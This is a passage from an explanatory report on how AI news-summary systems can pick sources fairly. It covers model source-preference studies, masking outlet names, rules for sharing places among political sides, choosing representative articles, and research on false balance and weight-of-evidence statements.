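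The simplest remedy is to keep one report from each group of copies. When Metales and colleagues did this with real articles into which they had inserted claims, the share of copied false claims that Phi-4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Software that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten.

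### Models as raters of outlets

A developer could use a model to rate outlets that no company has reviewed. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, tested three older models on homepage text from 2,302 outlets. The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the outlets NewsGuard considered unreliable. They matched less often for the outlets it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable. Some disagreement was likely because a homepage rarely shows whether an outlet corrects its errors.

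The models also agreed with MBFC on more than 90% of outlets with high or low credibility. Outlets in the middle were harder to classify, with GPT-4o mini rating 75% of them unreliable, Llama 3.1 66% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half. These models would therefore be least useful for judging outlets near a reliability floor.

Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models also mislabelled right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centre or left-leaning ones. Conservatives already accuse NewsGuard of being too hard on the right, and the models rated these outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did. The models' labels for political lean mostly matched those of NewsGuard and MBFC. A model may therefore be a reasonable first guide to a new site's lean, but a person should check the model's reliability rating, especially if the site leans right.

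### Bias or a response to quality

Favouring an outlet isn't always a mistake. Suppose two outlets report contradictory casualty figures and exactly one is correct. If the first outlet gets such figures right 90% of the time, the second 60%, and their errors are independent, the chance that the first is correct is:

(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

An outlet's record is useful evidence when the model can't check the facts itself. It gives the model much less reason to prefer that outlet's account of why parents oppose a mandate, where it matters more whether the article sets out their reasons fully and fairly.

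Some evidence suggests that models respond to quality. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a language model and human volunteers wrote notes correcting posts on X, and the model's sources had higher average ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) than the volunteers' sources. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model images of the same news articles under eight mastheads and asked whether each was a credible news source. The model's confidence in "yes" over "no" ranged from about 99.8% for the New York Times to 1% for the National Enquirer. The order of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, although eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate.

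Liao and Cao consider the model's trust mostly justified, with some errors. For example, it ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, while MBFC ranks them the other way round. They also compared well-sourced articles with versions of the same facts that contained warning signs, and found that the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. The masthead should have counted for a lot, because their question was about the source rather than the article.

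Agreement with professional ratings can't show whether a model favours reliable outlets or is biased against conservative ones. Right-leaning outlets get lower ratings on average, so either tendency would lead to many of the same choices. A researcher could distinguish them by comparing outlets with similar reliability and different politics. For example, Lin and colleagues' combined scores for Common Dreams, on the left, and Fox News are almost equal. If a model saw the same article under both names and nearly always chose Common Dreams, reliability wouldn't explain it. Fox News is much better known, so the test would need many pairs of outlets matched for size as well as reliability.

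A second test would be to make the favoured outlet's article worse, perhaps by removing its named sources, and check whether the model changed its choice. Song and colleagues did something similar with shopping, hotel and academic searches, using pairs of results in which the better result met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. The models chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Reputation is useful when a model can't judge the content, but here it often outweighed a difference that the model could see.

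Song and colleagues also showed how training can turn a useful association into an unfair preference. They trained three models on pairs of products from invented shops, with one shop supplying the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products met the requirements equally well, the models chose the one from that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When each shop supplied the better product half the time, no preference developed. News models could learn to favour certain newspapers in the same way if the people who grade their answers during training usually prefer answers that cite those newspapers.

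### Newer models

Most of the models in the news experiments are small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, which date from April 2025, and other models that mostly have 15 billion parameters or fewer. Schuster and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on products, hotels and academic papers, but not on news. They swapped the source labels on pairs of results that met the same requirements and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured shop's label. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for academic papers. All twelve models favoured the preferred label in all three areas, and within the Qwen and Llama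 families the newer models had stronger preferences. These results give no reason to expect source preference to disappear as models improve.

Some labels have little effect on recent models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the logic of comments on news stories. People were more forgiving of bad arguments labelled as written by a human, while the models' scores barely changed with the label. These labels identified the type of author, not a news outlet, and the comments contained everything needed to judge their logic. A model may rely less on labels when it is asked a specific question that the text can answer.

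*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. It scored each cited source on its type, such as official records or journalism, and on whether a government controlled the outlet. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.5, whose sources scored 74.3. Claude made more claims per answer, but that doesn't explain the gap, because about 4.3% of its claims were false, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5.

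*NewsBench* did not swap labels, so it can't show whether these models would choose the same articles under other outlets' names. Testing that would take a new version of the AllSides test, with recent articles and the strongest current models. Until someone runs one, a developer should assume that a new model has source preferences and measure them.

### Keeping the preference out of the choice

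One option is to hide the outlets' names and web addresses while the model chooses. Song and colleagues compared showing the address alone with showing all the source information in eleven models, and in nine of them the address alone produced more than 80% of the full effect. Software should also remove bylines, slogans and phrases such as "told Fox News". Some models may still recognise a famous article or an outlet's style, and hiding names won't correct a preference for one side's arguments.

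Hiding names also removes information the system needs, such as whether a government controls the outlet. The system can apply its reliability floor and remove copies while the names are still visible, then hide them only from the model that makes the final choice. The model can then write from articles labelled "Source 1" and "Source 2", and software can put the real names back into the finished summary so readers know who reported what.

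Another option is to replace the model's choice with a fixed rule, such as using the most recent eligible article from each lean. A rule is easy to publish and gives the same result every time. But this one would select the most recent article even if it were only three sentences long, and it depends on the rating companies' labels. A compromise is to fix the number of articles from each side and let the model choose within each side with the outlets' names hidden. If the names were visible, the model's preferences would still decide which right-leaning outlets were included.

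If the model sees outlets' names, the developer should audit its choices by repeating the label-swap test on articles from the system's own searches. With 200 independent choices between equally good articles, an outlet's share should fall between about 43% and 57% if the label makes no difference, so a share of 65% would be strong evidence of a preference. The developer should repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes, since DeepSeek-Llama and Llama-3.1-8B show how much further training can alter a model's preferences.

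## Dividing places among the sides

Hiding outlets' names limits the effect of a model's preferences, but someone still has to decide how many articles each side gets and which ones. Both decisions depend on how the system defines a side.

### What counts as a side

The easiest method is to treat the political left and right as the sides, since rating companies have already labelled the outlets. A system can also use the parties to the event, such as a company and the residents suing it. Or it can compare the claims in the articles and treat each distinct position as a side.

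Labelling sources by political lean works when the left and right disagree about the question in the story. In the American dispute over data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, they often don't. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) describes a meeting in Murdock, Nebraska, where conservative farmers and the state's Sierra Club, an environmental group, sided against union leaders who wanted the jobs. President Trump also supports data centres, but the Republican governor of Texas halted new approvals until audits had measured the effect on the electricity grid, and the Democratic governor of New York ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, proposed a national moratorium, while two prominent Republicans, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, called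 for more regulation of AI or more caution about it.

Voters' views don't always follow party lines either. Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, commissioned a poll of 4,118 registered voters in May 2026. Democrats supported a national moratorium on new data centres by 66% to 19%, and Republicans supported it by 55% to 28%. If a system used left-leaning outlets to argue for a moratorium and right-leaning ones to argue against it, readers would wrongly think that most Republicans opposed it.

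Sources chosen by lean label can also represent most of a party and still miss an argument. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reports that the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702, a law that lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications overseas. Critics say it also allows warrantless surveillance of Americans who are in contact with those foreigners. Most Republicans voted for the extension and most Democrats against it, but 22 Republicans opposed it and 42 Democrats supported it. A right-leaning outlet that backed the law would represent most Republican members but not the libertarians on the right who, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), have historically agreed with progressives about surveillance.

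Using the parties to the event avoids this problem. For Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre complex planned in New Mexico, the parties include Oracle, the company that announced it, and the Center for Biological Diversity. The center persuaded the state's supreme court to halt use of water from a new well until the case ends. A lawsuit makes the parties easy to find, but the method favours organisations with lawyers and press officers over people such as Jesus Rodriguez, who travelled more than four hours from his small farm to join a protest. He told reporters that politicians of every party care about money, not the land.

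The sides also change with the question, so a system should settle on a question before it looks for sides. According to Axios, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and state senator Kristen Gonzalez both backed a pause on data centres, but Hochul ordered a one-year pause and Gonzalez had previously called for three years. They belong on the same side if the question is whether to have a pause, but on different sides if it is how long the pause should last.

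### Grouping articles by their answers

*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) describes DiverseSumm, a dataset that starts from questions in this way. The researchers took recent stories from Google News and had GPT-3.5 write questions about each one. GPT-3.5 then extracted each article's answer to each question, and a second model grouped answers that meant the same thing. The researchers kept a question only if at least 30% of the sources answered it and their answers differed. People then checked that each answer addressed the question and appeared in at least one article.

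The finished dataset has 245 stories with ten articles each. On average, a story has 2.49 questions, and each question has 3.41 groups of answers. Two sides would therefore be too few for many stories. A single list of sides for the whole story would also often be wrong, because outlets that agree on one question may disagree on the next.

Good questions are hard to find, at least for a model as old as GPT-3.5. In a trial on ten stories, it read one article per story and wrote 200 questions, of which only ten met both requirements. When it read several articles chosen for their different answers, 19 questions met them. A model that reads only one outlet before deciding what the dispute is about will probably miss questions that matter to the other side.

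The 30% requirement can also remove a side's main concern. On the Florida page, right-leaning outlets supplied 5% of the articles. If only those outlets had asked whether the state has any right to require vaccines, the question would have missed the threshold. A lower threshold would keep it but also let in more trivial questions.

A later paper, *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), found that 78.3% of DiverseSumm's stories had three or fewer questions, so some articles addressed none of them. The researchers had GPT-4o write ten more questions for each article, whether or not other articles could answer them, so an outlet with an unusual concern gets as many new questions as any other.

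Grouping by answers takes more computation than looking up a label, and the model can misjudge which answers mean the same thing. For example, it can treat "pause construction for a year" and "stop construction" as one position. Lean labels are still useful as a check. If every article behind a position comes from left-leaning outlets, the system can search for right-leaning outlets that hold it before concluding that none do.

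### Rules for sharing the places

Once a system has its sides, it can share the places equally, in proportion to coverage or in proportion to public opinion. For each side, the rules are:

equal allocation = places ÷ number of sides

proportion to coverage = places × (the side's articles ÷ all articles in the pool)

proportion to public opinion = places × share of the public that holds the side's position

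*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), a paper on summarizing social media posts, calls an equal division among the sides "equal fairness" and a division in proportion to the source material "ratio fairness". It also lets a developer set any other target, which could be each side's share of public opinion.

The formulas rarely give whole numbers. The largest remainder method, which some countries use to share out seats in parliament, first gives each side the whole-number part of its share. It then gives the remaining places, one at a time, to the sides with the largest fractions.

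Suppose a government proposes charging drivers by the mile, and a summary has room for six articles. A search finds 18 articles from left-leaning outlets, which all support the charge, five from right-leaning outlets, which all oppose it, and seven from centre outlets, which favour a small trial. A poll finds that 45% of the public supports the charge, 15% prefers a trial and 40% opposes both.

If places are divided in proportion to coverage, the left gets 6 × 18/30 = 3.6 places, the centre 1.4 and the right 1.0. The whole-number parts fill five places, and the sixth goes to the left because its fraction, 0.6, is the largest. Suppose the system applies a reliability floor that leaves 14 articles from the left, seven from the centre and two from the right. The table shows the results in the order left, centre, right.

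| Rule | Exact shares | Places | Exact shares after the floor | Places after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Proportion to coverage | 3.6 / 1.4 / 1.0 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 3.65 / 1.83 / 0.52 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Proportion to public opinion | 2.7 / 0.9 / 2.4 | 3 / 1 / 2 | 2.7 / 0.9 / 2.4 | 3 / 1 / 2 |

When places are divided in proportion to coverage, the floor leaves the right with no place in the summary, even though two of its articles passed. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If two more left-leaning articles had failed the floor, the shares would have been 3.43, 2.0 and 0.57, and the right would have gained a place with the same two articles.

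A developer can avoid this by calculating the shares from the whole pool and applying the floor only when filling the places. The split would stay at 4/1/1, and the system could use the better of the right's two remaining articles. But unreliable sites would still count towards a side's share, so a group could gain places for a reputable outlet by publishing many poor articles.

Equal allocation and proportion to public opinion keep two places for the right, but only two of its articles passed, so the system has to use both. If one is a short rewrite of the other, the two places present only one article's arguments.

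**Equal allocation** suits readers who want to understand a dispute, because a position takes about as long to explain whether two outlets hold it or twenty. It also prevents a group from gaining places by publishing more. But the result depends on how the system counts the sides. The opponents of data centres include farmers worried about land and environmentalists worried about the climate. If the system treats them as one side, they get three of the six places. If it treats them as two, they get four.

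Equal allocation can also give places to a side that doesn't exist. The centre outlets in the invented case have their own position, but real ones often only report what happened, so a third of the places may go to articles that take no position. And the rule gives a position with almost no evidence as much room as one with a lot.

**Proportion to coverage.** The case for giving each side places in proportion to its share of the articles is that a summary should compress its sources without changing their mix. *Fair Abstractive Summarization* used ratio fairness in its experiments for this reason. Splitting a side in two also has little effect on its total places, because the two halves divide the same articles. But a side's article count depends on how many newsrooms it has and how much they publish, neither of which makes its arguments better. Reprints also raise a side's share, so the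 system should remove them before counting.

Dividing places in proportion to coverage can leave a small side with none. On the Florida page that CJR described, it would give four of six places to the centre, two to the left and none to the right. The surgeon general's case for ending the mandates would then reach readers only if a centre or left outlet reported it.

Dividing places in proportion to public opinion corrects for newsrooms and politicians whose views differ from the public's. In Heatmap's poll, majorities of both parties supported a moratorium that many politicians in both parties were reluctant to back. Even if the system counted only Republicans, leaving out those with no opinion, supporters would get four of the six places.

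Most breaking stories have no poll, and a poll can go out of date quickly. Just over four in ten Americans opposed a new data centre near their home in the autumn of 2025, compared with more than seven in ten the following May. If six places were divided according to those polls, opponents' share would have risen from about two and a half to more than four. The developer also has to choose whose opinion counts, since the people of Murdock have more at stake in a local data centre than voters in another state. A minority may also need space in the summary because most people have not heard its reasons.

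A compromise is to give every side one place and divide the rest in proportion to coverage. In the invented case, this produces 3/2/1 both before and after the floor. The left gets more places than the right because it supplied more articles. The system still needs a rule for which positions are serious enough to get a guaranteed place, because otherwise anyone with a website could claim one.

### How strict the shares should be

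Some researchers allow a margin around proportional shares. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) borrows a test from American employment law called "no adverse impact", which usually says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The paper applies the test to how often a summary includes each group's posts. It does not argue that any one rule is fairest.

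The test is too strict for a summary with few places. In the invented case, the 4/1/1 split uses 22% of the left's articles, 14% of the centre's and 20% of the right's. The centre's rate is 64% of the left's, so the split fails, and no other way of dividing six places comes closer. A developer could instead apply the test to totals across several hundred stories, where rounding matters much less.

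An AI can also divide places by argument instead of by article. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures whether a summary includes the same proportion of each side's distinct opinions. In its example about product reviews, a summary that mentions 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones leans negative. This method often gave very different results from proportional representation. It has an advantage for news because ten articles that repeat one argument count as one opinion, but it gives a trivial opinion the same weight as a central one.

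*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) compares a summary to an elected committee. The original statements are the voters, and the ten statements in the summary are the winners. The researchers calculated how large a budget each voter would need to "buy" the winners it approved of. A large budget suggests that a group got more than its share. In one test, statements about education and youth needed an average budget of 0.29, while those about infrastructure and transit needed 0.12. A developer could run the same calculation on positions in the news to find which ones a summary underrepresents.

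Readers don't always judge a summary's fairness by whether each side gets equal space. In *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021), six people judged summaries made up of 15 tweets each. On tweets about the 2016 presidential election, most of them called a summary very fair when it had similar numbers of pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets, and very unfair when it had far more of one. On tweets about the MeToo movement, the balance between male and female authors had no correlation with their judgements. They cared much more about whether the summary included the different opinions.

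The likely reason is that the party labels matched what the election tweets argued, while an author's gender was a poor guide to what a MeToo tweet argued. That supports defining sides by position. But the test had only six judges, and it can't show whether they would prefer equal or proportional allocation, because the researchers drew each summary from a pool split almost equally between the groups, and both rules called for nearly the same mix.

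### Which article speaks for a side

After the system gives a side two places, it has to choose the two articles, and a poor choice can misrepresent that side even when each side has the same number. Weissert and Bryan's report includes two Republican critics of data centres. Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, said in an advert that Silicon Valley could build its "liberal empire" somewhere else. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer in New Mexico, said that residents had not received enough information and already had to cut their water use. An article built around Gray's advert would leave readers thinking that opponents mainly dislike technology companies' politics, while one built around Salopek's argument would give them a reason for opposing data centres that they could take seriously.

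The same can happen to the supporters. The AI could represent them with an article that repeats Trump's promise of "jobs and lots of money", or with one that gives readers figures they can check, such as the 1,500 long-term jobs and $4.7 billion in taxes that Oracle cited for Project Jupiter.

A system can represent each side with its **most typical article**, the one with the highest total similarity to the other articles on that side. Rajan and colleagues used this method to choose sentences in one version of their system. It is automatic and avoids outliers. But if most of a side's articles repeat a slogan, the typical article will too, and an article with several near-identical reprints can look typical because it resembles them.

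Choosing the most reliable article on each side reduces the risk of repeating a false claim. However, the most reliable outlet on a side may hold a view that most people on that side reject. AllSides found that recent opinion pieces about data centres in the Wall Street Journal were extremely supportive of them, and that the writers usually had a significant personal interest in AI, electricity or data centres. One writer, Ryan Rich, used his piece to announce his own company's €50 billion data centre project in Croatia. A system that chose the Journal's opinion section to represent the right because of the paper's reputation would give readers the investors' view and miss the 55% of Republicans who supported a moratorium.

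Choosing the **best-argued article** for each side gives readers the strongest version of its position, which they need to decide between the sides. But someone has to judge the arguments, and if a language model does it, its own preferences can still affect which ones it considers good. The best argument may also be one that few supporters use. Readers would learn little about why a Nebraska union wants a data centre from an economist's case based on national productivity.

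The developer can ask several people who hold a position whether an article explains their reasons fairly. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. Asking supporters is the most direct check against a caricature, but it is slow, and they may approve of an article that flatters them or repeats a false claim they believe.

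These standards work better in sequence than alone. A system could apply the reliability floor to remove the worst articles, drop any that supporters reject as a caricature, and pick the best argued of the rest. A company that publishes thousands of summaries a day couldn't afford to check every story with real supporters, but it could test a sample each month and use the results to correct the model's choices. A system should also look for financial interests like Rich's and choose another article or mention the interest in the summary.

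Taking similar numbers of articles from each side can hide how far each side's sources are from the centre. AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025) reports that 36% of the articles in its roundups in the first half of 2025 came from the left and 34% from the right. But AllSides labelled 47% of the articles from the right as Right and the rest as Lean Right, while it labelled about 31% of those from the left as Left and the rest as Lean Left. This may be because the right has fewer large outlets near the centre.

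### How AllSides and Ground News divide the places

AllSides aims to take a third of each day's articles from each of the left, centre and right. In the first half of 2025, 30% of the articles in its roundups came from the centre, and about 12% of the roundups had no centre source. AllSides suggests that centre outlets may not have covered those stories and that its Center category has shrunk.

The company also says the left's share rose from 33% in 2023 to 36% partly because it moved the AP from Lean Left to Left. That can't be right, because both labels count towards the left's total.

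Balancing sources across a whole day is a weaker rule than balancing them within each story. A site could publish ten articles from the left on immigration and ten from the right on crime and be balanced overall, but its readers would see only one side of each subject. AllSides' roundups usually avoid this by grouping sources with different political leanings on the same story. Anyone checking an AI system should count the sources from each side story by story.

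According to AllSides' *News Curation Principles*, the site aims to represent each side in good faith and does not look for "the most mockable" articles. It sets no minimum standard of reliability, but if false information appears in its feed, it later publishes articles that contradict the false claims. That may work for readers who visit every day, but someone who reads a single summary might never see the correction.

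Perigon's software selects hundreds of articles a day for AllSides by scoring their relevance. An editor has to approve an article before it appears in the main feed, although unapproved ones may show up in search engines. Gable and Brechter (2025) explain in *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI* that when AI has drafted a roundup, the site adds a line saying that its staff revised it. They have a different line ready for summaries published before human review, but said they were not publishing any. The reviewers come from across the political range, and at a meeting that CJR attended, each introduced themselves by stating their political lean. This gives someone from each camp a chance to object to a caricature, which is a simpler version of asking that side's supporters.

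Ground News also divided places equally when it launched its Frames feature in 2023, but it wrote a separate summary for each lean. It usually drew on two articles per lean, depending on how widely outlets had covered the story. The main Florida page had enough articles to fill every place, but the smaller page about the surgeon general's remarks did not.

Frames also used the model to compare how the sides framed the story and which facts each emphasised or left out. Ground News argued that the model added little bias because it had to summarise and compare without making value judgements. But a list of what a side left out depends on the model's judgement of what that side should have mentioned.

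### Separate accounts or one merged account

Separate accounts preserve each side's reasoning and vocabulary. Readers can see that one side discusses jobs while the other discusses water, which a merged account might obscure. They can also see how the system allocated places, since an empty space under "right" shows that it found nothing there.

However, separate accounts repeat the basic facts, and when they contradict each other, readers have to work out which is correct. A false claim in the left's account may go unanswered unless the right's account addresses it. Readers can also skip the sides they dislike. And if the accounts are labelled left, centre and right, a dispute like the one over data centres will appear to follow party lines even when it doesn't.

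A merged account can put a claim beside its rebuttal and state the shared facts once. But it also gives the model more power to choose which side comes first, how much space each argument gets and which arguments to drop. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests, people judged about 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries faithful to the articles, but the summaries covered only about 37% of the differing answers. Today's far more capable models would probably cover more, but the result shows that a merged summary can be accurate sentence by sentence and still leave out most of the disagreement.

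Little evidence shows which format helps readers more. CJR describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Curtis Bram, who surveyed more than 1,200 Ground News subscribers before and after they read four stories that one side of the media had mostly ignored. Three of the stories did not change their views. The fourth, about the Biden administration limiting the entry of Cuban refugees, made Republicans more supportive of open refugee policies. This suggests that coverage people would otherwise miss can sometimes change their views. But Bram did not compare separate summaries with merged ones, and Ground News subscribers are probably more open to other views than most people.

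Some services combine the formats. Society Speaks' *Our Methodology* describes a daily AI-written briefing that gives the essential facts of a story in three or four sentences, followed by left, centre and right perspectives. If the coverage is lopsided, the briefing also explains what might be missing. This format avoids repeating the facts for each side but still treats the sides as political camps.

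A better version would organise the summary by disputed question instead of by the three leans. For data centres in Nebraska, the shared facts would include Cass County's 12-month moratorium. The summary could then address whether the buildings create lasting jobs, reporting a union leader's point that a data centre built decades ago in nearby Council Bluffs, Iowa, still employs about 60 people. It could also address what happens to farmland, quoting the farmer who worries about the food supply. The system would allocate places within each question, so a side with a strong case on jobs but nothing to say about farmland would not need an article on both.

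Writing the shared facts is harder than it looks, because a sentence can seem neutral to one side and loaded to the other. One solution is to look for sentences that people on opposing sides both accept. The social network X does this with Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to posts and rate each other's notes. Its published algorithm predicts each rating as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

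The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes the high ratings to viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. To score high, a note needs good ratings from people who usually disagree. A news system could score candidate sentences the same way if it had enough readers from each side to rate them.

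Researchers at Google DeepMind have also trained a language model to write statements for groups that disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had people in small groups write their opinions on a political question. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them and chose one with broad support. It revised the statement after the participants criticised it. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

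Both methods work better for the points the sides agree on than for those they dispute. Supporters and opponents of a data centre might both accept a sentence about how much water it is allowed to use, but no honest sentence about whether it should go ahead will satisfy everyone. A system that kept only the sentences both sides accept would leave out the disagreement that readers came to understand. Agreement is also an unreliable test of accuracy, since two sides can share a mistake, and a side can reject an accurate sentence because it hurts its case.

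## When the evidence favours one side

Suppose a system cites two doctors who say vaccines don't cause autism and two campaigners who say they do. This follows the rule of equal allocation, but readers may conclude that the question is open. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A reliability floor doesn't prevent it, because a careful newspaper can accurately quote a mistaken campaigner.

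### Balance in climate reporting

In the best-known study of the problem, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 stories about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming. About 53% of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an emphasis closest to what climate scientists were saying. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% reported only the human contribution.

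In 1988 and 1989, most of the newspapers' coverage emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became the most common kind in 1990, after a small group of sceptics had become prominent and politicians had replaced scientists as the most-cited sources. The evidence for human influence was growing at the time, so the split between views in a set of articles can move in the opposite direction from the evidence.

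Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 stories about how to respond to global warming and found that 78% balanced calls for urgent, mandatory action against calls for caution and voluntary measures. They counted this as bias too, because scientific bodies had called for mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, objects that this confuses what the science shows with what people should do about it. The objection is sound, because physics can show that burning coal warms the planet, but whether to pay more for electricity now to limit the warming also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. The 53% is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78%.

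In 2021, Lucy McAllister and colleagues published a study of 4,856 newspaper articles from five countries, covering 2005 to 2019, and judged about 90% of them accurate on human-caused warming. An AI summarising recent climate news will therefore find much less false balance in its sources than in the 1990s. But it could easily reintroduce false balance if it must give each side the same number of places. If nine articles in ten accept human-caused warming, it will search for the one that doesn't and give that view equal space.

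### What readers conclude from one expert on each side

Counting articles can't show whether they misled anyone. Inkstain expressed doubt that they had, since surveys showed that most Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. Experiments can test more directly whether articles mislead readers.

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether adding one comment from each side changed how much agreement readers saw among experts. He deliberately made an effect harder to find by giving every reader an exact count of expert opinion.

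In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed on two. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% rejected it. They were divided on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some readers saw only the percentages. Others also saw two comments, one labelled as from an economist who agreed and the other as from one who disagreed.

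On the two statements that most economists accepted, readers who saw the comments perceived much less agreement than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the statements that divided economists. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

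One economist who disagreed that higher taxi fares at busy times raise consumer welfare wrote that the practice was "probably a good policy" but that some people would lose, which is hardly a dissent. Someone who skimmed this comment and a supporting one would still have seen one economist for and one against.

Koehler ran three similar experiments with films. People saw how many critics had given each film a good, mixed or bad review and estimated its overall score. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews, and they distinguished acclaimed films from mediocre ones less clearly. The effects were small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when people had to rate each excerpt, which made them read it. A news summary consists mostly of statements like these excerpts, so readers may give them more attention than they give a percentage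 mentioned once.

Han, Snook and Day (2024, *Not every story has two sides*) found the same pattern in a different field. They told 254 people about minimization, an interrogation tactic in which police play down the seriousness of a crime. Reading two opposing arguments made people perceive less agreement among experts, especially when the experts mostly agreed. In an earlier experiment by Jensen and Hurley, cited by Koehler, reading two conflicting news articles made people see more uncertainty on one scientific issue but less on another.

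False balance seems to affect people's sense of how far experts agree more than their own views on the subject. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked Americans what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%. The average estimate was 68.9% among those who had read nothing beforehand and 63.5% among those who had read an article giving contrarian scientists an equal voice. The article did not significantly change readers' own acceptance of human-caused warming or their support for climate policies. This partly supports Inkstain's doubts, although a single article is a weak test of what years of such coverage might do.

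### Telling readers where the experts stand

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling readers how experts or evidence divide between the positions. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments that tested it. Contrarian views on climate change led people to perceive less agreement among experts, even when presented alongside the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. When people then read a statement about the broader expert consensus, the drop disappeared, and some of their beliefs and perceptions were closer to the evidence than they would otherwise have been.

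In *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found that showing readers how experts divide between competing claims could remove some of the uncertainty they see in a lopsided dispute.

These results don't necessarily contradict Koehler's, because the experiments made different comparisons. Koehler gave all his readers an exact count and tested whether the comments would still mislead them, which they did. Imundo and Rapp tested whether people who read contrarian views did better with a statement than without one.

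Suppose 97% of experts agree on something. Readers of a balanced article without a statement of this consensus estimate the agreement at 60%, readers of the same article with the statement estimate it at 85%, and readers who see only the statement estimate it at 92%. Adding the statement raises the estimate by 25 points, but the article still lowers it by 7. Koehler's design would detect the 7-point drop, and comparing the article with and without the statement would detect the 25-point gain.

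The results of Cook and colleagues fit this explanation. People who read about the 97% figure before the balanced article gave an average estimate of 86.1%, compared with 63.5% for those who read only the article. That is a large improvement, but still 11 points too low. No group read the 97% figure without the article, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from the article and how much from people not believing the figure.

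The form of the statement may also matter. Koehler used a table of numbers, which people tend to find less persuasive than individual comments. He cites a study by Dixon and colleagues on vaccines and autism, in which numbers offset false balance more when they appeared with a photograph of scientists. A text summary could get some of the same effect by naming the organisations that reached the conclusion and saying what they examined.

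A statement can also fail with the readers who most need it. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about the climate consensus made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming. Acceptance can therefore rise on average while falling among people who distrust the experts.

### Extra speakers, warnings and replies

A developer might try to avoid false balance by giving the better-supported side more sources. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested a television version of this idea in three experiments with 887 people, most of them students at German universities. Participants learned about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock discussion between supporters and opponents of the vaccine. Some versions had three guests on each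 side, and others had five supporters and one opponent.

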